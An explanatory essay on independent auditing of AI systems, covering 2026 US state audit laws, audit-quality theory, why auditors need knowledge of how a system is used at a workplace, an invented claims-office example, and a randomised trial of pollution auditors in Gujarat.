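# Independent auditing of AI systems: what outside auditors can verify, and what they miss when they do not know the work

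## What an independent AI audit is and who requires one

An independent AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, by a party that had no role in building or using the system and has no stake in the result. The auditor compares the evidence with criteria fixed beforehand and reports whether it meets them. The practice is new in AI and takes its name and much of its method from finance, where outside accountants check the books that companies show to investors. Illinois became the first American state to require yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers, under a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

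An auditor must be independent to be free to report bad news. The auditor must also understand the system, and if it is already in use, understanding the software is not enough. The audit requires workflow knowledge, which means knowing who acts on the system's output, when, and under what pressure, and how the records used to score it were produced. But the people who have most of this knowledge usually work for the organisation being audited.

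### Kinds of audit and their neighbours

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relation to the company being audited. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of the field, describes first-party audits as those done by a company's own staff, second-party audits as those done by contractors, and third-party audits as those done by outsiders who have no contract with the company. An accounting firm that the company pays for an audit is therefore a second-party auditor. The ProPublica journalists who showed that a score for predicting reoffending falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones were third-party auditors.

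The American laws of 2026 set a looser test. They count a paid outside firm as independent if it has no other financial tie to the client and its fee does not depend on its findings. The difference has already caused a dispute. When pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, promoted a peer-reviewed "third-party audit" of its software, many researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

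The phrase "third-party assessment" is looser still. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses it for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify a model or system. These are different jobs. In a model evaluation, a tester gives a model a set of tasks and reports a score. An audit may use that score as evidence, but it ends in a judgement about whether someone met a requirement. A certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation met a standard, and its holder can show it to customers who never see the evidence. Consulting advice is for the client, who may act on it or ignore it. A firm that sells both advice and audits to the same client may end up auditing its own work.

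Every audit has a subject, criteria, evidence and an opinion. Under the Illinois law, the subject is a developer's compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, and the criteria are that section's requirements. The evidence is whatever material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents that the company publishes in redacted form. The opinion is a report, signed by the lead auditor, on whether the developer "substantially complied". An opinion also has a level of assurance, which is the degree of confidence it is meant to give readers and depends heavily on how much evidence the auditor saw.

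An audit can examine a model alone, a product (a model together with the instructions, data sources and tools that a company wraps around it), an organisation's controls (its rules, its internal checks and the people who answer for them), or a system in use at a particular workplace, with that workplace's staff, records and habits. A clean finding about one of these does not carry over to another. A developer with admirable controls, for example, can sell a tool that is useless in the hands of the customer who bought it. The article *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes AVERI, a body that former OpenAI staff founded to set audit standards, and shows why auditors need to separate the model from the product. An auditor may test a model under one system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives it) and treat the result as true of the product, and the company may then change the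 prompt. AVERI would therefore have auditors examine the vendor as well as the model.

Verifying a system means checking whether it meets a stated claim or requirement, while validating it means checking whether it does its intended job in the setting where people use it. A system can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, an engineer can verify in a laboratory that a smoke alarm sounds within the time promised on the box. That finding remains true even if the alarm doesn't protect the family who bought it, perhaps because it hangs next to the kitchen, goes off whenever someone makes toast, and no longer has a battery. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that a tool summarises customers' calls as accurately as its maker promised and never learn that the staff stopped reading the summaries. Verification requires a clear claim and enough access to test it, and validation also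 requires knowledge of the workflow.

### Who does the work

AI auditors come from several fields. Large accounting firms audit the biggest online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Consultancies such as Deloitte offer AI ethics work, and small firms such as ORCAA, run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, specialize in it. Cybersecurity auditing firms have also started auditing AI. Non-profits, university researchers, journalists and government bodies such as the American standards institute NIST also examine AI systems, often uninvited.

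The survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues is still the best early picture of AI auditors, though it is now dated. They listed 438 individuals and 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing, interviewed ten leading figures, and received 152 replies to a questionnaire. Only 56 of the respondents had ever taken part in an audit, and just 7% of auditors used a standard framework and set of tools. An internal audit lead at a social media company told the researchers that "there are literally no standards".

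The auditors mostly checked things a computer can measure. More than three quarters checked accuracy, fairness and the quality of training data, but only about half examined how the company worked or whether people affected by the system had any way to report harm. Of 43 auditors, 10 lacked the access they needed to the people who built or deployed the system, 15 lacked it to people who had dealt with the system in the real world, and 18 lacked reports of harm after its release. Auditors outside the company also had more trouble getting data or technical access. No first-party auditor lacked the access they needed, compared with 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors. This difference is unsurprising, but the percentages rest on only 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors, as respondents described themselves.

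Gaining access did not guarantee that an audit would lead to changes. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the auditee never made. Outsiders could seldom judge the work because most auditors published neither their methods nor their results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, four supplied audit results.

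The market has grown since then, by the British government's count. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the number of companies in the UK's AI assurance market at more than 524 and their contribution to the economy in 2024 at about £1.01 billion. The department thinks this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the adoption of AI come down. Assurance covers more than auditing, and developers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their own work) can do it themselves, so the 524 companies are not necessarily all independent auditors. Third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market and, according to the department, face numerous barriers.

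### The rules as of December 2026

Illinois has the firmest rule. The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside party every year to audit its compliance. The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, where a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

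Under the Act, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest and name everyone who worked on the audit. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor gets wide access, but the developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict their notes.

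The Act is less detailed on competence. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. A firm could therefore qualify by hiring experts. Expertise in models suits an audit of a developer's controls. It would be of little help in auditing how a hospital or bank later uses the model, but the Act does not require such an audit.

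California has passed two laws that regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. The first, which GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 813* (2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The California Senate's press release describes the framework as voluntary, and the statute does not require companies to hire one of these organisations in order to develop or use AI in the state. The benefit to a company that does so is modest. If someone later sues over harm from its system, an audit against a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The agency must also consider whether an applicant has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", and it has until 2028 to decide what level of expertise is sufficient.

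The companion law regulates the auditor's conduct in more detail. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI system in order to comply with state law. To register, an auditor submits a description of its business, any certifications, and a standard operating procedure with the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. Registration involves no examination. When conducting an audit, the auditor may not evaluate anything that it designed or operated for the client, and its report must disclose what it did not assess and where its access was insufficient. This disclosure may prove the most useful requirement in the law, because without it a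 reader can easily mistake a narrow audit for a broad one.

AB 1405 also has the widest competence rule of the American texts. The audit team must collectively have the necessary knowledge and skills, including "any specialized expertise necessary for the subject matter and scope of the audit". If an audit covers a clinic, one could reasonably read this as requiring someone who knows clinics. But the law also bars from the team anyone who, in the preceding 12 months, worked for the auditee in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. This protects the audit's independence, but it excludes recent employees, the outsiders most likely to know how the department really runs. The law is less strict about auditors going to work for the auditee. An earlier draft would have stopped them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted version only forbids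 individuals to seek or accept one while the audit is under way. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and competence rules by following their own profession's standards instead.

Virginia has so far ordered a study through HB 797, which does not require audits or set a test for auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the measure directs a legislative commission to investigate the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on the Illinois and California measures, so its outlook may be slightly optimistic.

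At the national level, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. Here too, the external auditor examines the developer's controls. The accord is a promise and creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

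Older rules cover AI in ordinary use. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a provider puts a "high-risk" system on the market. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring, lending and public services, and providers may assess most of these themselves. An outside "notified body" is required mainly for some biometric systems and for AI inside products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Notified bodies must be independent of the provider and have staff with experience of the relevant types of AI system and data. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028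 for AI inside regulated products.

### The complaint that the profession does not exist

Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column on a trade site for accountants, objects that the Illinois statute "describes a profession that does not exist". The objection is fair. The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which accountants have, but nobody has a generally accepted way to establish that a model could not help someone build a weapon. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge because evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended and experts disagree about which risks matter most. It is also hard to foresee how people will use a system after its release.

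The objection is stronger against the accord, which has no competence rule at all. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and would presumably gain from stricter entry requirements. Desai complains in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the signatories did not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor from A-LIGN, another assessment firm, makes a similar plea in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that careful auditors need protection from careless ones who undercut them. Stricter requirements seem to serve the public interest as well as the firms' own.

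The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certification for AI agents, have announced a joint offering. It pairs that certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security. Desai describes the offering as combining accountants' established assurance practice with technical testing of the agents, which is repeated every quarter as risks change.

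This is a sensible way to fill one gap. Accountants know how to weigh evidence about controls and technical testers know how models misbehave, but Desai is right that neither skill qualifies a person to assess every aspect of an AI system. Neither skill includes knowledge of the client's work, either. The American laws of 2026 have started with the auditor's credentials, but the people whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed in 2022 ranked the formal accreditation of auditors among the least urgent of 13 possible reforms. Of those surveyed, 73% wanted oversight divided among agencies that each know their own field, and one journalist who audits algorithms explained that "domain expertise is so important".

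## The theory: why independence and knowledge of the work both matter

The accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo proposed in 1981 that the quality of an audit is the chance that the auditor both finds a breach in the client's accounts and reports it. DeAngelo meant the chance as the market judges it, since investors cannot watch the auditor at work. The definition also suits AI if a breach means any failure to meet the audit's criteria:

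quality = P(find) × P(report, given found)

The chance that auditors find a breach depends mostly on what they know and what they can see. The chance that they report it once they find it depends on what they stand to lose. The chance that an audit reveals a breach is the product of the two, so if either is zero, the audit reveals nothing.

Suppose a bank wants someone to examine the tool that screens its loan applications, and the tool has a serious fault. The figures in this table are invented.

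| Reviewer | Chance of finding the fault | Chance of reporting it | Audit quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside consultant | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Inside reviewer | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Mixed team | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The consultant doesn't know how loan officers work and misses the fault more often than not. The inside reviewer would probably find it but has a boss who doesn't want to hear about it. Their audits are almost equally poor, but for different reasons, so they need different fixes. Making the consultant perfectly independent would raise audit quality only from 0.36 to 0.40, while teaching the consultant as much as the insider knows would double it to 0.72. Protecting the inside reviewer from the boss could raise quality to 0.80, while giving the reviewer more knowledge could raise it to 0.40 at most.

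In this invented example, the mixed team does best because it is assumed to keep most of the insider's knowledge and most of the consultant's freedom. A real team might do worse. If the boss pressured everyone and the team's chance of reporting fell below about 0.51, the bank would be better off with the consultant alone.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a similar product to model audits of AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act with little supervision. They set the chance that an auditor reports a fault it has found at 0.6 for an internal team, 0.9 for an outside firm that the client pays, and 1.0 for an auditor that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays. These values are assumptions, and experiments on who pays the auditor offer better evidence.

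Their more surprising result is that an outside auditor can catch fewer faults than an internal team. Some auditors now use AI to do the checking, and if the auditor's AI runs on the same model as the client's, it will tend to miss the same things. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults will both miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5%, and if the correlation is perfect, the second reviewer adds nothing. In their theoretical model, an outside firm that uses the client's own family of AI models catches and reports 8.9% of the faults that the client's system missed, in the categories it handles worst. An internal team with a different AI model and tamper-proof records catches and reports 51.6%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the mechanism is believable, and it could apply to people too. A consultant who learns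 about the work entirely from the client's managers may be financially independent and still have all of the client's blind spots.

### What the formula leaves out

DeAngelo's formula has no penalty for false alarms, so an auditor could get a perfect score by declaring every system faulty. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge the same gap in their own model. Suppose 10 of 100 systems have a serious fault. The consultant from the bank would report 3.6 of them on average. If the consultant also mistook unfamiliar but harmless practices for faults in a fifth of the 90 sound systems, that would add 18 false reports, and five out of six findings would be wrong. Ignorance of the work can plausibly cause false alarms as easily as it causes missed faults.

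The formula also doesn't account for the audit's scope. It counts only breaches of the audit's criteria, so a harm that the criteria don't mention cannot lower the score, however large it is. An auditor who checks only whether a lending tool treats men and women alike could score a perfect 1.0 while the tool rejects every applicant born abroad.

The score also does not depend on what happens after the report. Miranda Bogen directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and used to lead responsible-AI strategy at Meta. She says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). This fits the earlier survey, in which four in five auditors had recommended changes that the auditee never made.

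### The audit risk model

Accountants plan their audits with a different formula, the audit risk model, which has been part of American auditing standards since the early 1980s. Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that contain a serious error:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that an error arises. Control risk is the chance that the client's own checks fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it as well. The auditor can only estimate the first two but can control detection risk, by doing enough testing to bring the product of all three risks down to an acceptable level.

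Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an auditor of an office's AI tool will accept an audit risk of 5%. The auditor puts inherent risk at 0.8, because such tools often make mistakes, and control risk at 0.3, because a staff member reviews every output. Detection risk can then be as high as 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.21, so fairly light testing is enough.

This reasoning depends on the 0.3 estimate. An auditor who wrongly believes that staff catch most of the tool's errors will test too little and feel confident about the result. This is worse than only missing a fault, because the ignorance that causes the miss also makes light testing seem justified.

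### The case for outsiders

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health, and argues against leaving AI audits to insiders. The most obvious reason is that insiders have a conflict of interest. According to the paper, Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models, which later proved essential to its product plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

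Self-review can go wrong even when everyone is honest, because the people who designed a system have already decided which risks matter and tend to test for those. Raji and colleagues give the example of companies that make policing software. These companies naturally attend to the police who use it, but people in the neighbourhoods being policed may want something quite different from it.

Outsiders can therefore improve the chance of finding a fault as well as the chance of reporting it. NIST had no product to sell and plenty of technical skill, but for years it tested facial recognition software without measuring how errors differed between demographic groups. Gender Shades, an outside audit by the Algorithmic Justice League, drew attention to the problem. NIST later found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.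 The Center for Democracy and Technology likewise expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of perspectives and expertise.

Independence also matters for public trust, since even an excellent internal audit may fail to persuade the public. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

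If the client chooses and pays an outside auditor, decides what the auditor may examine, and has little obligation to act on the findings, the audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit", as Raji and colleagues put it. They would prefer a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* said that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. "Entirely" is a slight exaggeration, since journalists and academics also test systems uninvited.

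### CDT's conditions for a useful assessment

In *Assessing AI*, a report for CDT, Bogen (2025) starts from the purpose of an assessment, which may be to inform people about a system, judge whether its safeguards are adequate, communicate its effects to others, or change a company's behaviour. Different purposes need different methods. For example, red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to see how it fails, needs a broad group of testers with few restrictions if the aim is to discover unforeseen harms. A few specialists may do better at testing one particular safeguard.

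Bogen's other conditions are mostly practical. Assessors should decide before a test what result would be worrying, since otherwise they can explain away a bad one later. They should disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. They need enough time and money, and they should include people with non-technical expertise. Companies must also have some incentive to fix what the assessors find.

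The most important condition is that assessors study a system where people use it. Bogen expects independent inquiry after deployment to produce the most useful findings, but points out how hard this is for outsiders. Insiders have access to technical details, candid colleagues and the organisation's plans. Journalists and academics may be able to experiment only with the public version of a product, so their conclusions can be incomplete or misleading. Bogen suggests that insiders and outsiders exchange findings. That seems right, provided that insiders are willing to share findings that embarrass their organisation.

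Raji and colleagues disagree mildly with Bogen about how precise an audit's question should be. Raji and colleagues would replace "Is there bias?" with something like "Does the advertising platform violate a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act?" Bogen agrees that specific tests are more likely to lead to action, but warns against pursuing them at the expense of broader inquiry. The answer to a precise question is easier to verify, but whoever writes the question must already have a good idea of where the problem is, and an outsider who doesn't know the work can easily ask about the wrong thing.

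CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Bogen and two colleagues, September 2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, an auditor could protect a company by reporting no problems after examining an irrelevant question.

### How distance blinds

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, wrote the best-known account of what auditors check when they cannot check the work. Verma and colleagues quote his 1996 description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". An auditor can't sit beside every nurse or clerk, so the auditor checks whether the organisation has a system for supervising them and whether the paperwork shows that the system ran. The organisation knows this and produces the paperwork. After a while, everyone may be satisfied with records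 that only loosely reflect the work.

Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, describe an ordinary example from Japan, which then had no law requiring audits of AI as such. If a company used AI to prepare its financial statements, its financial auditors would check the design and operation of the controls around the AI. When NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, asked the public about AI accountability, some respondents made a harsher version of Power's complaint. According to NTIA's *AI System Evaluations*, they warned that audits can turn into "rote checklist compliance" and that industry can capture them.

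This argument can be taken too far. An insurer may handle a million claims a year, and nobody could recheck them all, so examining the controls is sensible if the controls work. Having to keep records for an auditor may also leave an organisation with useful records it would not otherwise have. Relying on controls becomes a problem when the auditor can't tell whether a control works or exists only for show.

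Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, showed how this can happen in the 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*. Suchman filmed people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system had a plan for each copying job and tracked users' progress through the few things it could detect, such as button presses. It could not detect their conversation, confusion or wrong guesses. Sometimes people misunderstood an instruction but did something that happened to fit the plan, and the system continued without detecting the mistake. Suchman argued that a plan is only one of the things people draw on as they respond to whatever comes up, so it is a poor guide to what they do. An auditor who has only a process chart and a computer log is limited in roughly the same way as the help system.

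Safety researchers, notably Erik Hollnagel, make a related distinction between work as imagined and work as done. Work as imagined is the work as procedures describe it and managers picture it. Work as done is what staff actually do, including when two people are off sick and the printer is broken. The two often differ through no one's fault, because staff adapt the rules to keep things going. This is why staff can bring a workplace to a halt by following every rule exactly. An auditor who compares the work with the manual will find many deviations, and has to understand the work to know which ones are dangerous.

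Andrew Selbst and colleagues applied a similar idea to AI in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They describe a "framing trap", in which people who want a fair outcome examine only part of the system that produces it. For example, a court might use a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers can make the score's error rates equal across racial groups, but the court's decisions may still be unfair if judges follow the score for some defendants and ignore it for others.

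Audits often measure the model and neglect the full system in which people use it. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite earlier research in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI concerned the model and only 3% concerned the full system. They also criticise a 2025 paper that set out to audit AI systems for classifying melanoma but measured only properties of the models, such as sensitivity, the share of real melanomas that a model catches. That figure would stay the same even if a dermatologist ignored the model's output or trusted it too much.

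### An invented claims office

Suppose an insurer uses an AI tool to flag claims that look invalid. A clerk reviews each flag, and the insurer refuses the claim if the clerk upholds it. The tool's vendor advertises that human reviewers agree with 95% of its flags, and the insurer hires an outside auditor to check that figure.

The auditor obtains the complete log for 100 flagged claims, confirms that nobody has altered it, and finds that the clerks upheld 95 flags and overturned 5. The auditor correctly reports that the vendor's statement is true, but then writes that the tool is 95% accurate, which doesn't follow from the count.

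A clerk can uphold a flag with one click but has to write a justification to overturn one, which takes 20 minutes. The log doesn't record this difference, though anyone who had worked in the office for a week would know about it.

A second team now reviews the same 100 claims without seeing the tool's flags or the clerks' decisions. The insurer mixes in some unflagged claims so that the team can't guess which ones were flagged. The team's decisions agree with only 60 of the 100 flags.

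So 40 flags were wrong. Even if the 5 flags the clerks overturned were all wrong, they let 35 other wrong flags through, and the insurer refused 35 valid claims. If some of the 5 were right, the insurer refused more valid claims, up to 40. The clerks caught at most one error in eight. Correcting all 40 would have taken them 800 minutes of writing justifications, more than 13 hours, compared with 100 minutes for the 5 flags they did overturn.

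Sampling error can't explain the difference, because with 100 claims the 60% figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The second team could also have made mistakes, but it would have to be wrong about at least 35 claims for the 95% figure to be right.

The 60% is the tool's precision, the share of its flags that are right, not its accuracy. Accuracy also depends on how many invalid claims the tool failed to flag, and the log contains only flagged claims.

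The auditor correctly verified that the clerks agreed 95 times, but mistook their agreement for validation of the tool. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn about a related mistake with the phrase "integrity is not coverage", meaning that a record can be impossible to tamper with and still describe only part of what matters. They propose attaching a note to every important record saying whether the observation was completed, what population it came from, and what it excluded. The auditor would have learned from such a note that the unflagged claims were missing, but would not have learned about the 20 minutes, because the log of the clerks' decisions was complete.

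The same misunderstanding makes the audit risk calculation wrong. The auditor in the earlier example assigned a control risk of 0.3 to controls like the clerks' review. If the review misses 35 of 40 errors, control risk is closer to 0.875. With the same light testing, audit risk is then 0.8 × 0.875 × 0.21, or nearly 15%, about three times what the auditor was prepared to accept.

A few questions would have exposed the problem:

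- What does a clerk have to do to disagree with the tool?
- How long do clerks spend on a flag before upholding it, and is that long enough to read the claim?
- Do they see the flag before they form their own opinion?
- Does the office set a daily quota, or hold overturned flags against the clerk?
- Did agreement rise when the office introduced the justification form?
- How many people appealed against a refusal, and how many won?

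The auditor could answer several of these questions from timestamps and appeal records, and none requires knowledge of machine learning. But the auditor would first have to suspect that agreeing with the tool was easier than disagreeing with it.

### Can the outsider simply ask the staff?

Interviewing the clerks would be a real improvement on reading logs, but an auditor could still miss the 20 minutes. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a procedure that includes an interview protocol, with questions for each group of people involved to establish whether they carried out their responsibilities. A clerk asked such a question could honestly answer that clerks review every flag and may overturn any of them. The 20 minutes would come up only if the auditor asked what overturning a flag involves, or if the clerk decided to complain.

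Staff also have reasons to be careful about what they tell an auditor. A clerk who admits to upholding flags without reading them is confessing to bad work, and will still have to work for the manager after the auditor leaves. Some safety researchers use "work as disclosed" to mean what people are willing to say about their work to a particular listener. This can differ from both the official description of the work and how it is actually done.

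The client may also control who talks to the auditor. Raji and colleagues describe an analysis of PricewaterhouseCoopers' monitoring methods, which found that the accounting firm's audits had omitted several major violations. The analyst blamed this partly on managers, who had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Watching the work is better than hearing about it, but people behave differently when they expect a visitor. In a study of 205 hospitals in England's National Health Service, patients perceived the hospitals as cleaner during inspection periods.

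An outsider can avoid much of this by choosing the interviewees, speaking to them in private, arriving unannounced and watching someone work through a pile of claims. An auditor who does these things is learning how the work is done, so this approach still depends on knowledge of the work.

Learning the work also takes time, and auditors who spend longer with a client may become less independent and more lenient. Raji and colleagues call this the "bias-expertise tradeoff". An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that monitors were more lenient with places they had inspected before. Auditors might avoid this by learning the work from other clients in the same industry, and accounting researchers have studied how much that helps.

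### How often audit methods involve people who know the work

The August 2026 review by Davis and colleagues gives some idea of how often published methods involve people who know the work. They screened 4,259 documents, found mostly through database searches in November 2024, and kept 58 that covered more than the model, including how an AI system's parts fit together or how the system fits its surroundings. Domain experts, such as radiologists for a radiology tool, had a significant role in 44.8% of the 58, and end users in 39.7%. Developers appeared in 46.6%.

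These shares are probably too high for AI auditing as a whole, because the review excluded audits that examined only a model. Nearly two-thirds of the documents also propose or conceptualise an approach rather than apply an existing one, and it is easier to include a domain expert in a proposed method than in an actual audit. However, some of the methods check technical matters, such as whether two pieces of software exchange data correctly, where a nurse or claims clerk would have little to add.

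Even in this favourable sample, auditors who knew the work were rarely independent. Nearly three quarters of the audits used an internal approach, and Davis and colleagues conclude that most lacked an external, independent auditor. They think access is a likely reason, since insiders already have the data and the authority to examine it.

Involvement can also take very different amounts of effort. According to one radiology paper in the review, a radiologist and a data scientist must "sit together for hours" and read every case in which the AI failed. Few methods examine who actually makes the decisions once a tool is in use. Only 6.9% of the documents assess oversight, defined in the review as whether people have clear authority over a system and exercise it. One of them examined how social workers kept or changed their own risk scores in relation to an algorithm's, which is close to the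 question nobody asked in the claims office.

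## Experiments on who pays auditors and what they may see

A company can pick a lenient auditor if it chooses its own, and can withhold evidence if it decides what the auditor may see. The best evidence on payment comes from a trial of pollution audits in India, and the evidence on access comes from experiments on AI models whose faults the researchers already knew.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

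Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to have an outside firm measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors. Regulators, plants and auditors all agreed in private that the reports were unreliable, even though audit teams needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, the regulator recertified them every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

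Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial of an alternative, which they ran with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants to follow new rules, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

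- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which was enough to pay for the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

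The repeat visits, or back-checks, also gave the researchers a measure of actual pollution. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This table compares the results for eight air and water pollutants.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the legal limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
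| Readings over the legal limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 28.8% | 5.4% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors had also avoided making the plants look suspiciously clean. They reported airborne particle levels in a narrow band just below the limit for 73% of plants, while the colleges found only 19% in that band.

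By a rough calculation from the table, auditors reported about 35% of violations under the old rules and 86% under the new ones. In their model of AI audits, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an auditor paid by the client will report 90% of the faults it finds. That looks optimistic compared with the results from Gujarat, although the comparison is imperfect because some of the auditors there never looked for faults.

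Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. In terms of DeAngelo's formula, the auditors already had the skill to find violations, and the new rules gave them the money to look and a reason to report them.

About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

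Honest audits made the dirtiest plants cleaner, probably because those plants had more reason to fear severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

#### Why the trial can't say which part worked

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor with a higher fee and no back-checks could keep the extra money without auditing more carefully. An auditor who faced back-checks but still depended on plants for work would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would also achieve little if the fee didn't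 cover the cost of taking samples.

The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses for accuracy began in the second. This suggests that the bonuses themselves helped, but the researchers did not randomise when the bonuses began, so something else could have changed at the start of that year.

The package is therefore better evidence for a complete reform than for any single part. Raji and colleagues' proposal to pay AI auditors from a central fund resembles one part of the package. The Illinois law resembles the package less, because the developer still hires the auditor, who may hope to be rehired the next year, and nobody has to repeat any of the auditor's tests.

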